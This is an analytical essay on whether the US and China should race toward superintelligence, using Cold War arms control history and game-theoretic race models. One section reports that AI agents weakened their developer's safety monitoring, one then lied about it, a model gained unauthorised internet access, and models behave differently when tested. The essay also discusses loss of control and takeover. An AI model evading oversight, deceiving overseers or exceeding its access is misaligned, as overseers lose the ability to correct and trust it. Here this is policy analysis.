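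Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the talks. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown American bombers where to find Soviet atomic plants. Many officials in Washington expected to keep their monopoly for years and wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. Stalin had started a crash atomic bomb program in August 1945.

In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, according to Soviet cables described in David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center. His diplomats had warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Holloway does not think this meant Stalin wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give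 up his.

The Baruch Plan is poor evidence that the superpowers missed a safe alternative to the arms race. Only the United States had the bomb, so any sequence of steps toward international control would have left one side exposed.

### The ban nobody offered Truman

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led some American scientists and officials to demand an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. That October the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission against it. Its members thought the effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. But they saw the weapon as a means of killing civilians on a vast scale, and believed the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb.

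Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop the weapon. The two men did not think the pledge needed inspectors, because nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and other countries would probably detect the explosion from a distance.

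President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, reconstructed the episode in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options his advisers gave him, which were to race or to hold back alone. In his view, they should also have given him the option of offering Moscow a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which would have let scientists in both countries continue their theoretical work.

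Bundy found no record that anyone had studied Fermi and Rabi's idea or asked them to elaborate on it. He blamed the bitterness between the two camps and the secrecy that kept the few people who knew about the issue from discussing it widely. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate could start. The opportunity for a ban ended with the first American test in November 1952, since a country with a working design had much less reason to accept one.

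The offer would have risked little. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons, later compared American and Soviet tests. He concluded that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet hydrogen test and still caught up in time, protected meanwhile by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepted this on technical grounds, but he thought no president could have survived the political damage if the United States had held back alone and the Soviet Union had then appeared to pull ahead.

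Stalin would probably have refused a ban or broken it. In June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's decision, Soviet officials assigned the physicist Igor Tamm to study a hydrogen bomb. His group included the young Andrei Sakharov, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Soviet leaders formed the group because of information from Klaus Fuchs, which they took as proof that the Americans were working intensively on the weapon (Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*). Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. Holloway also doubts that Stalin would have held back.

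Sakharov's judgment is strong evidence against the majority's plan, which relied on the United States setting an example. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's plan, because a Soviet test would have released the United States from its pledge. Their offer was worth making even with a small chance of success, because failure would have done so little harm.

### The test moratorium and the 1963 ban

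In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if others did. It had resumed by the time the United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, but it stopped again a few days later. None of the three tested for almost three years, although they had no treaty. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first.

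The Soviet Union gave two days' notice before resuming tests on September 1, 1961, then exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months, including the largest ever tested. Soviet engineers had clearly been preparing in secret, while the American laboratories needed until April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere. This embarrassed President Kennedy, but it did not come close to erasing the American lead in warheads.

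Kennedy nevertheless tried again. In a June 1963 speech, he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the two countries and Britain signed a treaty in August. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends a similar method for AI called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One state takes a step small enough that it loses little if its rival does nothing. It invites the rival to match the step and goes further only if the rival does.

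The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three, so the treaty allowed underground tests. The United States alone carried out about 700 more underground tests. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the superpowers' weapons programs.

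### Limits on missile defense

In 1972 both superpowers gave up trying to defend their whole territory against missiles. The Antiballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site each. Even if all 100 interceptors each destroyed a warhead, a country retaliating with 1,000 warheads would still deliver 900. Neither side therefore needed more missiles just to get past the other's defenses.

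Missile defenses were easy to verify because they needed enormous radars, which take years to build and show up in satellite photographs. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide from them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation until 1989, when they admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The radar could not have protected the country by itself, and the United States had found it in plenty of time to respond.

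The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defenses against countries such as North Korea. But for thirty years the treaty had given each superpower a limit on the other's defenses that it could not have secured alone.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. He and his advisers thought them slow and unpredictable, and believed nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The international ban that followed in 1972 had no inspections.

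The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the scale of the program only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

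The Soviet germ weapons program is the clearest case of a rival exploiting American restraint, but it doesn't show that Nixon chose badly. He could risk being wrong about Soviet intentions because the United States hardly needed the weapons he was giving up. They would have added little to the nuclear arsenal's ability to deter a Soviet attack, and they would not have protected anyone from an accident. The Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons it never used and accidentally killed some of its own citizens.

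### The cuts of 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. They failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across its republics. President George H. W. Bush feared that some would go missing. On September 27 he announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and would stop carrying short-range nuclear weapons on its ships. He asked Gorbachev to do the same.

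Gorbachev announced similar cuts on October 5. By mid-1992 the Soviet short-range weapons were back in Russia, and the American stockpile had fallen from about 19,000 warheads to under 14,000. By comparison, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate.

Bush and Gorbachev saved time by leaving out inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not carrying out everything it had promised. But Bush had risked little, because the weapons he gave up were mostly meant to stop a Soviet army that was already leaving Eastern Europe.

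### The conditions for success

Restraint was easiest when the weapons were of little use to the country giving them up. This was true of the biological weapons Nixon renounced and the nuclear artillery shells Bush withdrew, and largely true of missile defenses, which an attacker could overwhelm for less money. But giving up such weapons changed the arms race least. The superpowers did not agree to forgo the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb or multiple warheads, which at least one of them badly wanted.

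Verification mattered most when cheating could be dangerous. The test ban and the missile defense treaty limited activities that each side could monitor from outside the other's borders, and both held up well. Compliance with the biological weapons ban could not be checked this way, and the ban failed. The 1991 cuts show that countries can sometimes do without inspectors if both already want the weapons gone.

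Parity helped the United States and the Soviet Union limit the size of their forces, because equal numbers were an obvious bargain. That bargain was not available in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. But Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on the test ban when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so a country that is behind may accept a limit that does not keep it from catching up.

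Rivals can also share an interest in restraining other countries. Allison points out that each superpower would have liked a nuclear monopoly but preferred a world with two nuclear powers to one with many. The two therefore cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Kennedy had expected 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s, but there are nine today. The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to adopt American electronic locks designed to prevent unauthorized launches, since a stolen or misused Soviet weapon could have hit an American city.

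### Did the Soviet Union respond only to strength?

In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown summed up the objection to restraint: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The stockpile numbers partly support him, and no Soviet leader before Gorbachev made cuts comparable to the American ones.

But the American cuts of the 1970s and 1980s were a poor test of Soviet reciprocity. They were mostly in short-range weapons, and Moscow worried far more about long-range ones. The United States also attached no conditions to the cuts. When American presidents offered a specific exchange, as in 1963, 1972 and 1991, Soviet leaders accepted it. Brown's remark is a good argument against expecting a rival to match unilateral restraint, but not against offering to exchange concessions.

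A related objection is that the Soviet Union negotiated seriously only after an arms build-up. Allison notes that the treaties limiting warheads came after decades of racing. The best evidence is the 1987 treaty that eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and similar missiles, but Moscow refused. After the American missiles arrived, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles if the United States destroyed 846. Nixon likewise began building a missile defense before he traded most of it away.

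These cases show that a weapon can be useful as something to give up in exchange for a rival giving up a similar one. However, the Soviets first responded to the new American missiles by walking out of the talks, and they signed the treaty only under Gorbachev. The missiles also added to the dangers of 1983. A lead can also make an agreement harder, as it did with the atomic bomb in 1946 and with multiple warheads in 1970. A ban on a new kind of weapon has to come before the build-up it is meant to prevent.

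### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. It had held each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the inspections did not resume. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had already ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

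The Trump administration promised a new era of arms control with more countries, but Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, complained in September that the administration had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China. The United States, Russia and China are all modernizing their nuclear forces, and China has never accepted a limit on its nuclear forces. A government considering an AI agreement today therefore has fewer working inspections and less recent negotiating experience to build on than it would have had in 2010.

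### What inspectors could check about AI

Arms control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty, they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Experts from both countries could agree on what the reading meant. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

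The hardware is the easiest part of AI to check. A data center with 100,000 advanced chips might draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the buildings, the cooling equipment and the power lines. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so governments could try to track where the chips go. But ten sites with 10,000 chips each would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centers.

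It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data center looks the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Some researchers want to build devices into chips to prove what the chips have computed or to prevent forbidden uses. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the most flexible version could take several years to develop.

Even an inspector with access to a model could not be sure what it would do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users often get around this training, and anyone with the model's weights can cheaply undo it. China would therefore need to know that the Americans had not altered an approved model after inspection, and also that they had no other powerful model elsewhere.

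Inspecting AI also raises the problem that Zaidi and Dafoe describe in the Baruch talks. An inspector who can study a model closely enough to judge it may learn how to build a better one. In late 2026, a limit on very large data centers would be easier to verify than a limit on what models can do, but it would still allow dangerous progress through methods that need fewer chips.

### Reassuring a rival

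Patell and Guest also study how the United States could make its reassurances to China believable without giving up its lead in AI. This is difficult because a country planning an attack would also want to seem harmless until it was ready.

Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 100 to a peaceful United States, and an aggressive one would gain another 400 by dominating China afterward. A peaceful government might spend 50 to prove its good intentions, but so would an aggressive one, so China learns nothing from the expense. Now suppose the United States deposits something with a third party and loses it only if it attacks. A peaceful government risks nothing, but an aggressive one would still attack if it stood to lose less than 400, so the deposit would have to be enormous to convince China.

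Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could deposit a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. They admit that a country with powerful AI might take the chips back by force, or become so rich that it no longer cared about them. They also think Washington is very unlikely to agree to such a plan today.

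The nearer-term proposals are more modest. AI companies could train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and the government could publish rules for its own use of AI. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could limit the secrecy around weapons developed with AI. The wording would matter, because one earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-enabled attack that was over in hours and involved no soldiers. New rules for AI weapons would also risk convincing China that the United States was close to having them.

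None of these steps would reassure a Chinese government that was certain the United States could and would destroy it. But Patell and Guest argue that real leaders would be unsure of both, so a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack. This is plausible enough to make the easier steps worth taking. They would do less to persuade China to slow its own AI development, since a country can be uncomfortable with even a friendly rival's lead.

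### A new détente

Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wants the United States and China to go straight to arms control, without the decades of brinkmanship that came first in the Cold War. He proposes that they stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found serious flaws, one of them unnoticed for 27 years, in software that much of the world relies on. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months. Under Ferguson's plan, which he compares to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the two AI powers would keep the most dangerous systems away from criminals and hostile states.

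Ferguson thinks the plan would serve both countries. The United States has spent more on interest than on defense since 2024, and its war with Iran used up weapons that will take many months to replace, so it can't sustain an uncontrolled race. China is behind and has reason to fear an American attack before it catches up. He writes that the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up, but that China needs to discuss them now because it is behind.

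That last step is the weakest part of his argument. Stalin was also behind in 1946 and had reason to fear an American attack. He wanted to limit American weapons but kept building his own. A Chinese government in the same position might ask for an American pause and use the time to catch up, and American negotiators would expect this. But China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons then, which makes a balanced bargain easier to imagine.

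Ferguson's focus on criminals and hostile states is more promising, because neither government gains if a terrorist uses AI to design a virus. But China would have to give up more than it did when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Its companies win users worldwide by giving away their models, and an agreement to stop the spread of the most capable ones would end that strategy just as those models became valuable. The United States might have to offer something in return, such as access to chips.

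The talks so far have produced much less than this. The incident channel and the dialogue on testing that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 limit nothing. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in writing. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a computer's advice or merely approved it.

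The incident channel could still be useful. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, which also required no inspections or weapons cuts. The test ban followed less than seven weeks later, but by then the two governments had been negotiating over nuclear tests for almost five years.

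## Loss of control as a cost to the winner

If an AI acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse, it endangers the country that raced to build it as well as that country's rivals. Nuclear weapons also harmed the countries that owned them, but through accidents and contamination.

The closest nuclear parallel came before the first test, when some scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. The scientists calculated that the danger was tiny and went ahead, but nobody knows how to do a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

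### The incidents and the pause of 2026

Developers train AI agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and capable agents often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues say some systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, citing investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune. ABC News reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

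OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

These incidents are good evidence that today's agents sometimes do things their developers forbid, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because people could still shut these systems down. However, Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. A developer therefore cannot rely on a model that behaves well in a test to behave the same way in use.

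The pause lasted 11 days, a small part of the American lead. A problem that took six months to fix would use up most or all of that lead.

### Why the case for racing makes racing dangerous

Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

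If the leading country escapes the preventive attack discussed earlier, it still has to control the system it has built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely control is to fail, but they argue that the first assumption makes failure both worse and more likely. Failure would be worse because a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in ability. Methods that controlled the old system might not work on the new one, and developers would have little time to find others. A race would also draw people and money away from the search for new methods.

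The third danger is that the few people who control the system could use it to take over their own country. To come out ahead, a country has to avoid all three. If it has a 90 percent chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 51 percent.

An American superintelligence that could defeat China would not necessarily be able to defeat the United States, which weakens one step in this argument. It might defeat China with the help of American factories, satellites and soldiers, but it would not have their help if it turned on the United States. It could still do terrible damage, for example through cyberattacks.

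The argument is also weaker against racing for economic reasons. A government might hope for AI that multiplies its national income without threatening anyone's army. Losing control of such a system would be less dangerous, but coming second would be less dangerous too, so there is less reason to hurry.

### Who would control the system

Even a system that did exactly what its operators wanted could endanger the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system with a decisive advantage over foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home. A company, a project leader or part of the security establishment could use it to stage a coup. People want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and a superintelligence would have to refuse them too. Building one that refused such orders would take time and public debate, but a race would encourage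 speed and secrecy.

Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues share the fear but reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Chinese leaders face a similar risk, since a company or security agency with a superintelligence could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

Katzke and Futerman treat each country as a single actor that wants to survive. But leaders make the decisions, and their interests may differ from those of their citizens. A president or company head who expects to control the system may see the concentration of power as a benefit. A reader commenting on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, suggested that leaders might also hurry because superintelligence might cure aging and let them live much longer. The essay's author replied that most government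 leaders are not considering this, though the heads of AI companies might be.

If this objection is right, a race is more likely, but racing is still no better for the country. A policy can suit the people who choose it and still harm the nation, as with the offensive posture in Europe that Soviet generals liked. Showing leaders how a race would hurt their country may therefore not be enough to stop them.

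### Whether a lead would make AI safer

Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. They argue that this is true only if the government wants to use the lead that way, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

Advocates of racing also argue that slowing AI progress would slow safety research. They say that researchers need powerful systems to study, and that those systems may become good enough to do much of the research themselves.

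*Against racing to AGI* answers with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's simple picture of safe development. At any time, developers know how to handle AI safely only up to a certain level of ability, and tests can warn them when they are about to cross it. But a warning helps only if the developer can stop, and a race makes stopping harder. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so a race would reduce the value of that research.

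A race also gives researchers less time with each generation of AI. If racing doubles the speed of progress, a model that would have been the most advanced for a year is overtaken after six months. AI systems doing this research could make up some of the lost time by working faster, but they need computing power that a racing company would rather use to build the next model.

Learning to control AI would not remove all the dangers either. People could still misuse a system that obeyed them, or a rival could attack to stop them from finishing it. Competition could also lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, even if each system did what its user asked.

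However, a country can reduce some of the danger without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues recommend that it share what it learns about controlling AI, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

### A model of racing and pausing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model of AI racing that most later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. More surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about one another, because a team that learns a rival is just behind has more reason to skimp on safety. Inspections that confirm a rival is keeping an agreement may therefore make a race less likely, while intelligence about exactly how close the rival is may make a race more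 reckless.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adapted this approach to ask when pausing would serve a country's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose once between racing and pausing. The result depends on five quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far the leader is ahead | 0 or 0.2 |
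| *W*, the winner's advantage | How much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| *C*, the cost of lost control | How bad it is for both countries if the winner loses control | Varies |
| *σ*, uncertainty | How much luck affects who wins | 0.1 |
| *s*, safety | The chance that the winner keeps control | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

A country's payoff is 1 if it wins and keeps control of its AI, and 1 − *W* if its rival wins and keeps control. If the winner loses control, both countries get −*C*. When *W* is 1, losing to a rival has a payoff of 0, so *C* measures how much worse lost control is than defeat. The two are equally bad if *C* is 0, while if *C* is 2, the drop from defeat to lost control is twice as large as the drop from victory to defeat.

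When both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + *e*^(−gap/*σ*)). Racing effectively adds 0.15 to a country's capability, but it also brings a 15 percent chance of losing control if that country wins.

In the model, the alternative, "pausing," means developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. The name is misleading, because a country that pauses keeps developing and can still win.

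Suppose the two countries are equally capable. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent. It keeps control in 85 percent of those cases, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). When *C* is above about 1.6, that is less than 0.5, so neither country gains by breaking a shared pause.

Pausing alone is much harder to justify. A country that pauses while an equal rival races has only an 18 percent chance of winning, and the total risk of lost control is still about 12 percent. Racing too would raise its chance of winning to 50 percent and the total risk to only 15 percent. Pausing alone is therefore better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

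A clear leader, by contrast, may pause even when it knows the laggard will race. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both countries race or both pause, and 62 percent if it pauses while the laggard races. When *C* is 2 and the laggard races, pausing is worth 0.51 to the leader and racing is worth 0.45, so the leader pauses. The laggard then gets 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races. The total risk of lost control is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced.

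Roussel and colleagues give names to the four possible outcomes:

| Capability gap | *C* | Outcome | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 0 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Trust |
| 0 | Above 8.9 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Both race | Preemption |
| 0.2 | 1.4 to 3.6 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Subversion |
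| 0.2 | Above 3.6 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

The Trust outcome is the trust dilemma described earlier. If *C* is 3 and the countries are equal, each should pause when it thinks the other is at least 48 percent likely to pause.

### What the model implies for the United States and China

If the United States leads and China trails, the model partly supports the common American fear that China would use an American pause to catch up. A Chinese government would do so if it considered losing control only moderately worse than American domination. But the United States would still do better to pause, because its lead would protect it from most of the disadvantage and pausing would remove most of the danger of losing control.

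A bargain is also possible. When *C* is 2, the leader's position improves from 0.51 to 0.88 if the laggard pauses as well, while the laggard loses only about 0.09. The leader gains several times what the laggard loses, so it could compensate the laggard and still be better off. For example, if the loser could count on getting a little over a third of the value of winning, *W* would fall below 0.66 and the laggard would choose to pause. But such a promise would be hard to make believable, since a winner with a decisive advantage could break it.

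These numbers are hard to apply to the real race because nobody knows what gap in the model corresponds to a lead of six to nine months. At a gap of 0.2, the leader in the model wins nearly nine times out of ten. If American leaders thought their chances were closer to even, they would have much less reason to pause alone.

The model also supports only part of Aschenbrenner's argument. A country with a lead does give up less by being cautious, but the countries in the model start with a given gap and choose only once. The model leaves out the risks of racing for several years to build a lead and then slowing down.

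### What the model leaves out

Two other assumptions favor pausing. One is that a careful enough country can develop superintelligence with no risk of losing control. If careful development carried a 10 percent risk and racing a 15 percent risk, pausing would do much less good.

The model also assumes that getting superintelligence sooner has no value in itself. Two equal countries each have the same chance of winning if both pause as if both race, and pausing avoids the risk, so both are better off pausing together, however small *C* is. The model therefore can't show whether the real competition is a deadlock, in which each government prefers a race because it wants new medicines or faster growth as soon as possible.

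In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, *σ* measures how often the less capable country wins by luck. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one country always builds it. If *σ* rises to 0.2, cutting corners improves a country's chances of winning less. For equal countries, the threshold for a stable shared pause then falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to about 2.2.

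### Two other models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, reaches a gloomier conclusion about pausing alone. In its model, two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build artificial general intelligence gets *A*, and the second gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, *x*, of coming first.

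Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, so the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than *c*, a shared baseline pace is stable. Despite the report's title, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the values of *x*, *A*, *B* and *c*.

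Suppose *x* is 18 percent, as for the lone pauser in the earlier example, and acceleration brings a 15 percent chance of disaster. A shared baseline pace is then stable if the loss from disaster is more than about 2.1 times the difference between coming first and second. That is not far from the threshold of 1.6 in the other model, although the two models measure the loss slightly differently.

But in RAND's model, a country should always accelerate if it expects its rival to. The cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so accelerating adds no danger once the rival has done so. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that a careful winner prevents the disaster, which gives a strong leader a reason to stay careful. Their assumption seems more realistic if the first superintelligence can stop others from appearing. If a rival could still build a dangerous one afterward,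 the leader's caution would protect it less.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which the countries choose again each year until one of them succeeds. Restraint is easier to sustain if both countries gain more from steady progress than from an all-out race, because each can punish cheating by racing from then on. However, this threat weakens as success seems closer. Suppose the one-time gain from cheating, after subtracting the added danger, is worth 10. If the chance of success is 10 percent a year, a country will hold back if steady development gains it at least 1.1 more a year than racing would. If the chance is 50 percent, steady development has to gain it at least 10 more a year. An agreement made early could therefore break down as success nears, when it matters most.

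*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses an even simpler model, in which pausing means that nobody builds superintelligence. If a disaster would be *D* times as bad as winning would be good, a shared pause is stable when the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + *D*). If *D* is 9, the threshold is only 10 percent. The essay was a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of disaster was well above 50 percent, because a country that kept its promise to pause could not retaliate against a rival's superintelligence.

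The essay correctly notes that its threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. But as in any trust dilemma, the trust each country needs before pausing does depend on how bad losing would be. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, *D* is 9, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad, the required likelihood rises to 71 percent. Ash's worry about a secret project is therefore a good reason to demand better verification, even if both countries would prefer a shared pause.

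### How the answer depends on the danger

In each model, racing makes sense if losing control is unlikely or not much worse than defeat. Researchers disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The typical estimate for extinction itself was about 5 percent. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent to include lesser catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control.

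None of these figures quite fits the models. The survey covered the danger from AI in general, while a government deciding whether to race needs to know how much danger racing would add. If the added danger were 5 percent instead of 15, and cutting corners still gave the same advantage, equal countries would need a *C* of about 6.8 instead of 1.6 for a stable shared pause.

The same calculation complicates the advice to share safety research. Better control methods make a race less dangerous if it will happen anyway, but they could also tempt countries to race when they would otherwise have paused. Sharing is still likely to help while neither government is close to agreeing to a pause.

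How much worse losing control is than losing to a rival depends partly on one's values. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some Americans in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red." For someone who considers defeat as bad as extinction, *C* is 0, and racing is the right choice against an equal rival. But most defeats leave survivors who can recover. Russians, for example, still have a country even though the Soviet Union lost the Cold War.

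Roussel and colleagues assume that both governments put the same value on *C*. If they don't, the more confident one may determine whether both race. Suppose the two countries are equally capable, and *C* is 3 for the United States but 1 for China. China races whatever the United States does, and the United States then does better by racing too. The same happens if the roles are reversed. With more than two competitors, the chance that at least one is reckless goes up. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

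Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. They cite the warnings that leading researchers signed in 2023, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, and President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues note that his administration soon moved to dismiss many of the government's AI specialists. Public worry has therefore not led steadily to more cautious policy.

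The writers who argue for restraint are also a fairly small group. Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* as well as the Rendall and Roussel papers. Two of Roussel's other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Anyone can check the algebra, but other researchers might choose different values for the risk of racing, or doubt that a careful country could avoid the risk entirely.

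## Whether AI is too unlike nuclear weapons to compare

To argue from analogy is to predict that a case will turn out like a similar case whose outcome we know. Any two cases differ somehow, so a critic has to show that a difference affects something that caused the known outcome. For example, plutonium is radioactive and AI models are not. This matters for inspections, because radiation detectors can't find AI models, but a government that fears its rival's buildup will respond either way.

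Some differences strengthen an analogy. The risk of losing control of AI, for example, strengthens the case against racing. A list of differences is therefore of little use unless one knows whether each difference strengthens or weakens the analogy.

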